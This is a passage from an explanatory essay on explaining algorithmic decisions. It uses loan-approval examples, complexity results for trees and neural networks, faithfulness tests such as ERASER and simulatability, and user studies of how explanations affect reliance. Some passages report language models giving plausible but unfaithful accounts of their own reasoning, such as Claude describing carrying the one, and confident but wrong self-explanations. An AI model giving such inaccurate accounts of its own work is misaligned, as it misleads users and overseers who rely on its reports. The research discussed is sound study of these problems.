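### Features, steps and training

The answers so far have concerned features of the input. The applicant could also ask what steps the software went through, or how it came to use those steps. Miller invents a conversation between a user and a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles and similar animals. The user asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", and it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks why it inferred eight, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals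 in its training pictures were labelled "spider". The three replies explain the same label, first by the input, then by the computation and then by the training.

Two programs can reach the same decision from the same input by different steps. Suppose two banks use the two-of-three rule. One bank's program runs all three tests and counts the passes. The other's checks income, then debt, then history, and stops as soon as the result is certain. The programs make the same decision for every possible applicant, so the sufficient reasons and the counterfactuals are the same at both banks. But the second program stopped after the applicant failed the income and debt tests, and never checked her account history.

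Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have shattered without her, because Billy's aim was just as good, but people still say her throw was the cause and his was not. Halpern's definition gives the same result if the model includes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Likewise, if a model of the second bank includes the fact that its program never found a failure in the account history, the income and debt failures were causes of the refusal and the short history wasn't. At the first bank the short history was part of a cause, although nobody could tell which bank was which from their decisions alone.

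The steps also don't determine where they came from. If managers wrote the rule, the applicant can ask them why they required two passes and not three. But suppose a third bank trained a small network on its old decisions, and the network now gives the same results as the rule, which anyone can confirm by checking all eight combinations of passes and failures. The network adds 0.9 for passing the income test, 0.7 for debt and 0.6 for history, and approves anyone who scores above 1.2, so an applicant needs at least two passes. An engineer who knew these weights still wouldn't know why the old decisions followed that pattern. Loan officers may have habitually forgiven one failed test. Someone who knew about that habit couldn't work out the weights either, since adding 1 for each pass and approving above 1.5 would give the same results.

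In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that different people need different kinds of explanation, adapting David Marr's levels of analysis from cognitive science. Engineers who want to improve a loan model need to know which internal quantities lead from the input to the output, while a bank clerk only needs to know what to enter and which result to pass on. Zednik considers many explanations of the same system equally legitimate, though some are more useful than others to a given person.

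### Choosing among true answers

Several explanations of a decision can all be true, just as the people who blamed the tyre and the drink for Lewis's crash were both right. Which one the applicant gets matters when the person explaining and the person asking want different things. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call a situation cooperative when both want the same thing, as when a doctor and a patient both want an algorithm to detect cancer early. A bank and a loan applicant are in what they call an adversarial situation, because their interests differ. Since a complex system's decision usually has many plausible explanations, they warn that the provider may end up with one that makes the decision impossible to contest.

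Raidl and colleagues mainly worry about explanations whose accuracy is hard to test, but the problem remains even when every explanation is accurate. Suppose the applicant failed the history test only because the bank overlooked an old account. The bank writes to her that she failed on income and debt, which is true and enough for a refusal. If the letter is all she has, she has no reason to check the bank's record of her account history. Correcting the record wouldn't get her the loan by itself, but she would then only need to pay off £2,400.

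Leaving out a reason may do little harm in one letter but mislead someone who reads many. Suppose most applicants who fail the account history test are recent immigrants, and the bank cites only income and debt to everyone who fails all three tests. A regulator could read a thousand of these letters, all true, and never see account history mentioned.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that whoever selects a counterfactual also gains power over the person who receives it. A correct counterfactual helps the recipient get what they want, but when the stakes are high, they may have little choice but to follow it, whether or not it makes sense to them. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. A bank has less power, but if it wanted loyal customers, it could advise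 applicants to keep their accounts open longer whenever that was one of the changes that could reverse its decision.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but Pamuk points out that existing methods typically produce only a few, and that some of the best are designed to produce one. With the lending rule, the bank can easily avoid having to select among reasons by writing, "You failed all three tests and needed to pass two." This would also prompt the applicant to check her account history. With forty inputs, there may be too many sufficient reasons to list, or even to find, so somebody has to choose which to give. The applicant can help choose by naming a foil, as she did when she asked about her brother. But she can only name foils that occur to her, and she would be unlikely to ask about an account that the bank had overlooked.

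## Why complete access may not yield an explanation

A bank that applies three published tests can explain a refusal correctly in several ways. A bank that uses a neural network may have no correct explanation short enough to give, even if it publishes everything. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Full access supplies every number in the computation.
2. An explanation of one decision must be short enough for a person to follow, and must say what would have changed the outcome.
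3. Nothing guarantees that a learned computation has a short and accurate summary.
4. So access does not guarantee an explanation.

The conclusion does not rule out short explanations for most decisions by trained models, and people with access might be able to find them.

Full access supplies the numbers, provided that the records include the random draws and the batch sizes. Anyone who has the weights can also easily test whether a particular change would have reversed a decision, by changing the input and running the model again. The applicant with an estimate of 23 per cent could replace "self-employed" with "employee" in her file, rerun the calculation and see whether the estimate fell to 20 or below. But even if a change would have reversed the decision, that may not be enough to explain it.

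### A rule with no summary

Suppose a bank records forty yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and for each one the bank tossed a coin to decide whether to approve or refuse. It publishes the complete list, so a refused applicant can look up her combination and confirm the result.

She then looks for a sufficient reason, a set of her facts that guarantees refusal. For 35 of her forty facts to be enough, the coin must have come up "refuse" for all 32 combinations of the other five. One of these is her own, which was refused, and the chance that the other 31 were all refused too is about one in two billion. There are 658,008 ways to choose which five facts to leave out, so the chance that any set of 35 is enough is about 3 in 10,000. Every sufficient reason for her refusal therefore almost certainly contains at least 36 facts.

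Counterfactuals are much easier to find. Changing any one of the forty facts leads to a different coin toss, so about twenty of those changes would each have got her the loan. The bank could write that it would have approved her if she had not been self-employed. This might be true, and she could check it by looking up one entry. But a counterfactual can be short and true and still leave out nearly everything the decision depended on. The bank could have written the same about some nineteen other facts, and if she gave up self-employment and also moved house, the next coin toss might go against her again.

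No bank lends this way, and a model that has learned real patterns from its data will be more orderly than a list of coin tosses. The example proves only that a fully published rule can lack a short summary. To judge how close trained models come to lacking one, it helps to start with the models people find easiest to read.

### Redundant steps in decision trees

A decision tree is a chart of questions. The software starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each answer, and stops when it reaches a decision. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant who is self-employed or has missed a payment in the past year. The first question in its tree is whether the applicant is self-employed. If so, the software refuses the applicant. If not, it moves on to the question about missed payments.

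An employee who has missed a payment is refused after both questions. The missed payment is enough by itself, and being an employee doesn't count against her. Yet the obvious explanation, reading out her path through the tree, lists both that she was not self-employed and that she had missed a payment, as if both were reasons for the refusal.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that rearranging the questions can't always fix this. Suppose the bank has ten grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. The tree has to check them one after another, because it can't approve anyone until it has ruled out all ten. If the only ground that applies to an applicant is the one checked last, her path will contain ten facts, nine of them in her favour. This can happen whatever order the bank chooses, and with n grounds the path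 can be n times as long as the reason.

The same thing happens in published trees. One predicts reoffending from age, previous offences and juvenile crimes. It predicts that a 20-year-old man with two previous offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. His path through the tree includes the lack of juvenile crimes, although the tree would have made the same prediction if he had committed some.

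Izza and colleagues measured how common this is in trees that two programs had learned from public datasets. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths contained at least one unnecessary fact in trees from Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9 per cent did in trees from the other program, ITI. In one tree trained on lending data, 73 per cent of the paths were redundant in this way, and they covered 80 per cent of all possible inputs. Deep trees can be much worse. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had a length of 40 where five or six facts were enough. The researchers also list 24 example trees from textbooks and articles that each have a redundant path.

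Short summaries of these decisions exist, and finding them takes little computation. A program can drop each fact from the path in turn, and put it back if the tree could then reach a different decision. This took less than a third of a second per tree on average. So the redundancy isn't evidence that learned computations lack short summaries. It shows that a record of the steps isn't yet an explanation of the outcome, even when a person can read the whole model. The path correctly records what the program checked, but a person who wants to know why it refused her has to do more work, or have software do it.

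### The cost of finding a short reason

That extra work can be much harder for other models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer questions about one decision made by a decision tree, a neural network or a linear model (one that only adds up weighted facts, like the loan model with forty weights). They assumed that all inputs and outputs were yes or no.

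Computer scientists call a task tractable if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so that doubling the size might multiply the work by four or eight. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete task, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. In the table, "quick" means tractable.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
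|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Check whether certain facts guarantee the decision | Quick | Quick | About as hard as an NP-complete task |
| Find the smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Quick | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Count the possible cases with certain facts that the model would approve | Very hard | Quick | Very hard |

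The third row is the search for a smallest sufficient reason. This is quick for a linear model because a computer only has to rank the facts by how strongly they favour the decision, then take them from the top until the decision is certain. The third bank's small network, with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and a limit of 1.2, was a linear model. For someone who passed all three, the two largest weights add up to 1.6, which is above the limit, so those two passes are enough.

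Finding a small set of inputs that guarantees a neural network's decision belongs to a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP because even checking a proposed answer is hard. If someone claims that three of forty facts guarantee a refusal, a checker has to rule out an exception among the 137 billion combinations of the other 37. The search remains just as hard even when only small changes to the other inputs are allowed, according to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025).

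These results show that even when a short reason exists, a person with full access may have no practical way to find it. They don't show that short reasons are rare. They also concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and the networks people actually use may be easier to explain. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva objects to the widespread belief that a task intractable in theory must be intractable in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, can take exponentially long but hardly ever does, and programs that solve NP-complete logic puzzles have improved enormously over two decades.

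A reason from which no fact can be removed is often enough for the applicant, even if it isn't the smallest one, and a program can find one quickly for a tree. For a neural network, however, a program that removes facts one at a time has to check after each removal whether the remaining facts still guarantee the decision, which is the hard task in the second row.

### Larger models and a fully known chip

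The definition of a sufficient reason causes a problem when applied to a language model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long report and wants to know why the model called the report pessimistic. No passage in her prompt guarantees that word regardless of the rest, which could include an instruction to reply in Latin. A sufficient reason would therefore have to include nearly the whole prompt. The problem comes less from the model than from requiring a guarantee against every possible change.

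Someone looking inside the model for an explanation can record any of its hundreds of billions of numbers, or change one and see what happens, but may not know what to look for.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether this kind of access leads to understanding. Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and that large enough recordings would reveal how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, on which they could perform any experiment they liked. Engineers already understand such chips at every level, so the researchers could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

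In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time while it ran old video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were essential to Donkey Kong but not to the other games. Each of these plays a small part in some general operation, such as addition, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

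The chip's designers wrote good short descriptions of it, but the methods didn't find them. So the study is evidence that access and standard analysis may not be enough to find a short description, but not that one might not exist. A trained network is harder to explain in one respect, because there is no designer's diagram to check a proposed description against. But researchers have since developed tools specifically for neural networks, so the failure of methods borrowed from brain research doesn't make the task hopeless.

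### Using simpler models

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a different model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black box models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. She wants developers to build models that people can understand from the start, and suggests applications in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

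Rudin can accept that access to a complicated model does not guarantee an explanation, but she challenges the assumption that a learned computation has to be complicated. If engineers restrict a model to short trees or a few weights before training, they know the result will be short enough to read. This seems right for a loan model with a handful of meaningful inputs, and the table above mostly supports her, since most of the tasks are quick for trees and linear models.

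A readable model may still need explaining. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva calls it a myth that such models are interpretable in themselves, partly because a path in a decision tree can contain more conditions than are needed to guarantee the result. In a decision list, where the first rule that applies decides the case, that rule can contain too few. In one of his examples, the second rule names three facts, but these guarantee its result only if the first rule doesn't apply.

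This criticism assumes that a readable model must give the shortest reason for each decision, but Rudin's proposal requires less than that. An applicant looking at the two-question tree can see that her refusal didn't depend on her being an employee, which she couldn't see in a list of 405 billion weights.

A more serious limit is that the reason for a decision can be long even when the rule is simple. If a bank approves anyone who passes at least 21 of 40 tests, and an applicant passes exactly 21, the only sufficient reason for her approval is the full set of 21 passes. The bank can still give her a short description of the rule, as it could with the three tests. But simple models are not available for every task. Nobody has written a short list of rules that a computer could follow to hold a conversation or summarise a report, so Rudin's answer works for many loan decisions but does little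 for people who use chatbots.

### Judging the design and the results

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call computer systems impossible to understand overlook the human decisions behind them. People build every system for a purpose, and whoever uses it has decided that it is good enough for that purpose. Outsiders can ask what the requirements were, which alternatives the builders rejected, and how they tested the result. They can also study the system's inputs, outputs and consequences. If a bank, for example, can't answer such questions, Kroll blames the bank rather than the mathematics, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

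He gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes go with high incomes. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model, and can do so without explaining any particular refusal of credit. Another example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used. The score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The journalists found this disparity by studying results, not by explaining individual scores.

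Kroll objects mainly to the second step of the argument, and his case is strong from a regulator's point of view. He denies that understanding a system requires a short account of each decision. He would rather have evidence about the design than an explanation of every output, and he warns that such explanations can be "just-so" stories.

A loan applicant could learn the bank's goals, its tests and its error rates, and still not know whether she was refused because she was self-employed. Kroll admits that it is hard to tell why a company showed a certain advertisement to a certain person, but he calls this "merely a design choice". Using a neural network is a design choice, but a bank that uses one can't simply choose for the network's calculations to have a short summary.

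### Summaries that leave things out

One could also object that the argument requires too much accuracy. Physicists often ignore air resistance when they calculate the fall of a stone, and the calculation still explains why the stone lands when it does. An explanation of a loan decision might likewise leave out factors that usually make little difference.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a precise version of this idea. It requires the decision to stay the same with at least a certain probability, say 95 per cent, when certain facts are fixed and the others vary, rather than requiring the fixed facts to guarantee the decision. This avoids the problem of the instruction to reply in Latin, since few prompts contain one.

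Under the looser standard, adding a true fact to an explanation can make it worse. The bank approved the applicant's brother because he passed the income and history tests, although he failed the debt test. If people are equally likely to pass or fail each test, the bank approves 75 per cent of those who passed the income test, but only 50 per cent of those who passed the income test and failed the debt test.

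A program can't find a good explanation just by removing facts until it has to stop, because removing two facts together may work where removing either one alone does not. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a reason of this kind with no superfluous facts is intractable in the worst case, even for a decision tree. They prove that the task becomes tractable for trees, under common assumptions, when the aim is to find which facts settle the decision on average across all applicants. So a bank may find it easier to learn which facts usually decide its cases than which facts decided a particular applicant's case. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, the reverse can be true for linear models, at least when the reasons must be exact.

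Leaving things out is often reasonable, and many decisions that have no short exact summary will have a good approximate one, but some have neither. At the bank that tossed coins, fixing twenty of the forty facts leaves about a million combinations. The bank refuses roughly half of them, so knowing those twenty facts is hardly better than knowing none when predicting its decision.

Physicists know when they can ignore air resistance in calculating how an object falls, and they wouldn't ignore it for a feather. Someone who summarises a neural network often has no theory of which details can be left out, and has to test the summary on other cases. Even a summary that passes may leave out what a loan applicant wanted to know. If the bank tells her that it refuses 95 per cent of people with her income, debts and address, she learns what usually happens to people like her, but not what distinguished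 her from the 5 per cent it approved. The difference might be a mistake in her file.

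## Faithful and plausible explanations

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a reader needs to know how well it matches the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation's faithfulness to a model's "true reasoning process" separately from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. For the bank's neural network, that reasoning process is just the calculation that turned forty facts into an estimate of 23 per cent.

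An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. When the bank with three published tests tells an applicant that it refused her because she failed the income and debt tests, its explanation is both. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one was plausible but unfaithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays partly from the marker that shows which side of the picture is left. The networks did rely on the marker, so an explanation that cited it would be faithful, but no doctor would find it plausible. An explanation is neither faithful nor plausible when a tool highlights the commas in a film review as the reason a model called it positive, although removing them doesn't change the model's answer.

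Plausible but unfaithful explanations are the most dangerous, because nothing about them prompts the reader to check. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge would probably ignore an explanation about commas, but might rely on a sensible-sounding, unfaithful one when sentencing the defendant.

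People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. Anyone who knew the model well enough to judge that wouldn't need the explanation, so when researchers ask people to rate explanations, they measure plausibility. Showing that explanations help people doesn't prove they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

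Faithfulness comes in degrees because an explanation is an approximation. It contains less information than the model, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such an input will usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. For example, a short rule that summarises the bank's network might match 97 per cent of its decisions about employees but only 60 per cent of those about the self-employed. A self-employed applicant would need to know the 60 per cent figure, which an average over all applicants would not show.

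### Incomplete, false, and wrong about the world

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose the applicant failed all three tests and the bank's letter mentions just income and debt. The letter is incomplete, but she can rely on everything in it as long as she doesn't assume it lists every reason. It would be false if it said she failed only on income and debt, or if it gave her address as a reason when the bank never considered it. A false letter may lead her to fix something that made no difference.

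An explanation can also be faithful to the model while the model is wrong about the world. In the X-ray case, researchers trained the networks on images of infected and healthy patients, then used a tool to highlight the regions that most affected the output. These included the side markers, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. When the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers had predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where the sources no longer differed in this way, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful, but recognizing that the markers were not a sign of disease required some knowledge of X-rays.

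Testing at more hospitals won't always reveal such a problem. Oh and Jin consider a model that detects illness from how the patient's body is positioned, when sick and healthy patients are positioned differently at every hospital anyone can test. The model would pass every test. To find out what it relies on, a researcher would have to create the missing case, a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and would need some medical knowledge to think of it. Even a model that was right about every possible patient might reach its answers through steps that don't correspond to anything in the body. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis about the world but can't establish it. By the same reasoning, if a bank's model counts self-employment against an applicant, a faithful explanation will show this, but it won't prove that self-employment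 makes people default.

### Deleting the evidence and keeping only the evidence

Since readers can't judge faithfulness, researchers test it by changing the input and running the model again. Two of the most widely used tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. A model can cite the same passages as people do without having relied on them, so agreement with the markings measures only plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues therefore added two measures of faithfulness:

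comprehensiveness = P(full input) − P(input without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(full input) − P(cited words alone)

P is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose P is 0.90 when the model classifies the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, and the explanation cites the word "superb".

1. Delete "superb" and run the model again. If the probability falls to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. A high figure is good, because it means that the answer depended on the cited word.
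2. Keep only "superb" and run the model again. If the probability is 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Here a low figure is good, because it means that the cited word was nearly enough to produce the answer.

An explanation that cited "plot" instead would probably do badly on both tests.

These tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. It fails whenever causes overlap. If a review calls both the acting and the music superb, deleting one "superb" may not change the model's output, even though the model relied on both. If an applicant failed all three of the bank's tests, an explanation that cited her income would get the lowest possible score for comprehensiveness, even though her income was one of the reasons.

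The tests also assume that the model treats the altered input normally. Reviewers don't write sentences like "The plot is thin but the acting is", so the model may react to the gap rather than to the missing word. Deletion is even less natural for a loan application, because every applicant has an income figure, even if it is zero. The tester has to replace it with another figure, such as the average or a successful applicant's income, and the result depends on which one they choose.

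A third assumption is that models which make the same decisions reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that several tests of faithfulness rely on it, but it is false for the two banks whose programs apply the two-of-three rule by different steps. Suppose each bank tells the applicant who failed everything that it refused her because of her income and her account history. Either bank would have approved her if she had passed those two tests, and failing them is enough for a refusal at either, so the explanation passes both faithfulness tests at both banks. But the program that stops as soon as the result is certain never checked her account history, so the explanation is false as a description of what that program did. Someone would have to examine the program itself to find that out.

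### Predicting the next answer

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the explanation is faithful on this point, even though not all birds can fly.

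The opposite happened when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was correct about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect the wrong answer from GPT-4 on the second question.

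For yes-or-no questions, the test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes ten related questions.
3. People read the explanation and infer how the model would answer each of them, or say that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the questions to the model and compare.

If the explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent. The researchers also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation implies answers to. An explanation about all birds is more general than one about eagles.

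GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right. Precision was similar whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer. It was not correlated with plausibility, so the explanations that people rated as more factual and coherent were no better at predicting the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

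The test relies on the model treating related questions alike and sharing the reader's background knowledge. If a model explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks, and then denies that pigs can, it may have contradicted itself, or it may not have classed pigs as omnivores. Chen and colleagues told readers to use their own knowledge because checking the model's background knowledge for every question would take too long.

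Simulatability also requires that a human can use the explanation. A computer could predict every output from a model's weights, so the weights are perfectly faithful in that sense, but they are almost useless to a reader. An explanation may also support good predictions without describing the steps behind a decision. For example, anyone who knows the two-of-three rule can predict both banks' decisions equally well.

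Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the answers just as well without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models make predictions before and after they see the explanation. Results from such comparisons differ. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), where another model made the predictions, explanations helped for every model evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used open-ended prompts on which models had made mistakes or behaved oddly, and found that explanations did not help any of five predictors. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Explanations may be more useful for routine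 decisions than for strange ones, though people are more likely to want them for strange ones.

### When accepted tests disagree

These tests can rank the same explanations in different orders, so they don't all measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four inputs, A, B, C and D. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Three explanations each cite two of the inputs as the most important.

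| Inputs cited | Score with only these kept (higher is better) | Score with these deleted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 7 | 5 |
| C and D | 6 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 6 |

The explanation that cites B and C is best on sufficiency, because the score stays highest when only those two are kept. Citing C and D is best on comprehensiveness, because deleting them lowers the score most. Citing A and B is worst on both tests.

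Yet a third accepted measure, infidelity, favours A and B. It measures how well an explanation that gives each input a number predicts what happens when the inputs change. Deleting A alone lowers the model's score by 12 points, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. An explanation that assigns exactly these numbers makes no errors when inputs are removed one at a time, and it ranks A and B as the two most important. A matters a great deal when the other three inputs are present, but A and B alone produce almost nothing.

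These results don't contradict each other, because each test checks a different claim. B and C can preserve more of the score than C and D, even if the model loses more of it without C and D. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified", meaning that it requires an explanation to be accurate but doesn't settle what the explanation claims. When a bank writes that it refused someone a loan "because of" her income and debts, it might mean that these were enough for a refusal, or that she would have got the loan without them. The bank should say which it means so that a tester can choose the right test.

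Sometimes the purpose of an explanation doesn't settle the choice either. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. A method from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 points each to the short history and the card use. A letter that gives two reasons would therefore name the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting the card use alone would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting either item in the letter. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's card use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

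Ranking facts by how much changing each one alone affects the decision would solve this problem but bring back the trouble with the but-for test. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are, the ranking would give neither fact any weight.

Scientists usually choose between measuring instruments by trying them on something they have already measured, such as boiling water for thermometers. Tests of faithfulness are hard to compare this way because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a trained network's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't supply the list because they don't know the reasons either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats all the tests as proxies for a decision process that nobody can observe directly.

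Researchers get around this by creating cases where they know part of the answer. Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so their test can at least detect a very bad explanation. Other researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers to see whether its explanations change, or add a hint to a prompt so they know what changed the answer. Such checks can show that a method or test doesn't work at all, but they are less useful for choosing between two reasonable explanations of an ordinary decision, which is the choice an applicant or regulator usually faces.

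### What explanations do to readers

A convincing explanation may influence readers even if they can't check whether it is faithful. Most experiments on this test whether explanations help people tell an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved picking the picture that completes a pattern. The students answered each puzzle first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either as text or as a heat map.

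| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation too | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident. The study found no gain in accuracy from the explanation, though with so few students it could have missed a small one.

In a larger study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20, one of which worked without AI. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong on four. Students who saw a fluent written explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2 per cent of those cases (about 13 of 80). Students who saw the AI's probabilities for the possible answers did so in 37.5 per cent (30 of 80).

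The differences among the four groups with AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the gap looks large. If the kind of help had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear in about one in 18 such experiments. The four groups also did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The group given explanations and the group given probabilities saw different wrong answers as well as different kinds of help, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised network called DCNet produced the probabilities. The paper was originally titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that a revision in August dropped the word "persuasion" entirely.

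Another study in the same paper suggests the opposite. Eighty students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten.

| Help given | Correct answers | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
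| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Here the AI's explanations clearly helped, and the students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI, which got 60 per cent right. But they still missed more than half of the AI's errors. One likely reason the explanations helped here is that a reader can check a verbal argument directly against a verbal question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues can't confirm this, because the models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the studies.

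This doesn't show that the explanations of the logic questions were faithful. A student who wants to know whether an answer is right needs an argument she can check, and a good one is useful even if the model reached its answer another way. But the loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, and she can't find that out by checking whether an argument is sound.

Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people follow an AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came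 from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a 2024 experiment with 136 participants, found that people who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more tended to do worse at the task.

According to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were less confident in an answer when its explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". The length of the explanation also affected their confidence.

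But explanations don't always have these effects. In a fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, they didn't change people's confidence. In an earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were overconfident in their wrong judgments, but less so with explanations than with retrieved documents. The content of an explanation matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent, which fits the idea that people benefit from explanations they can check.

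People also don't necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Each solution appeared in six formats, including an ordinary chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. The solutions were originally correct, but the researchers inserted a single error into some of them. The participants had to find the faulty step or say there was none.

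| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

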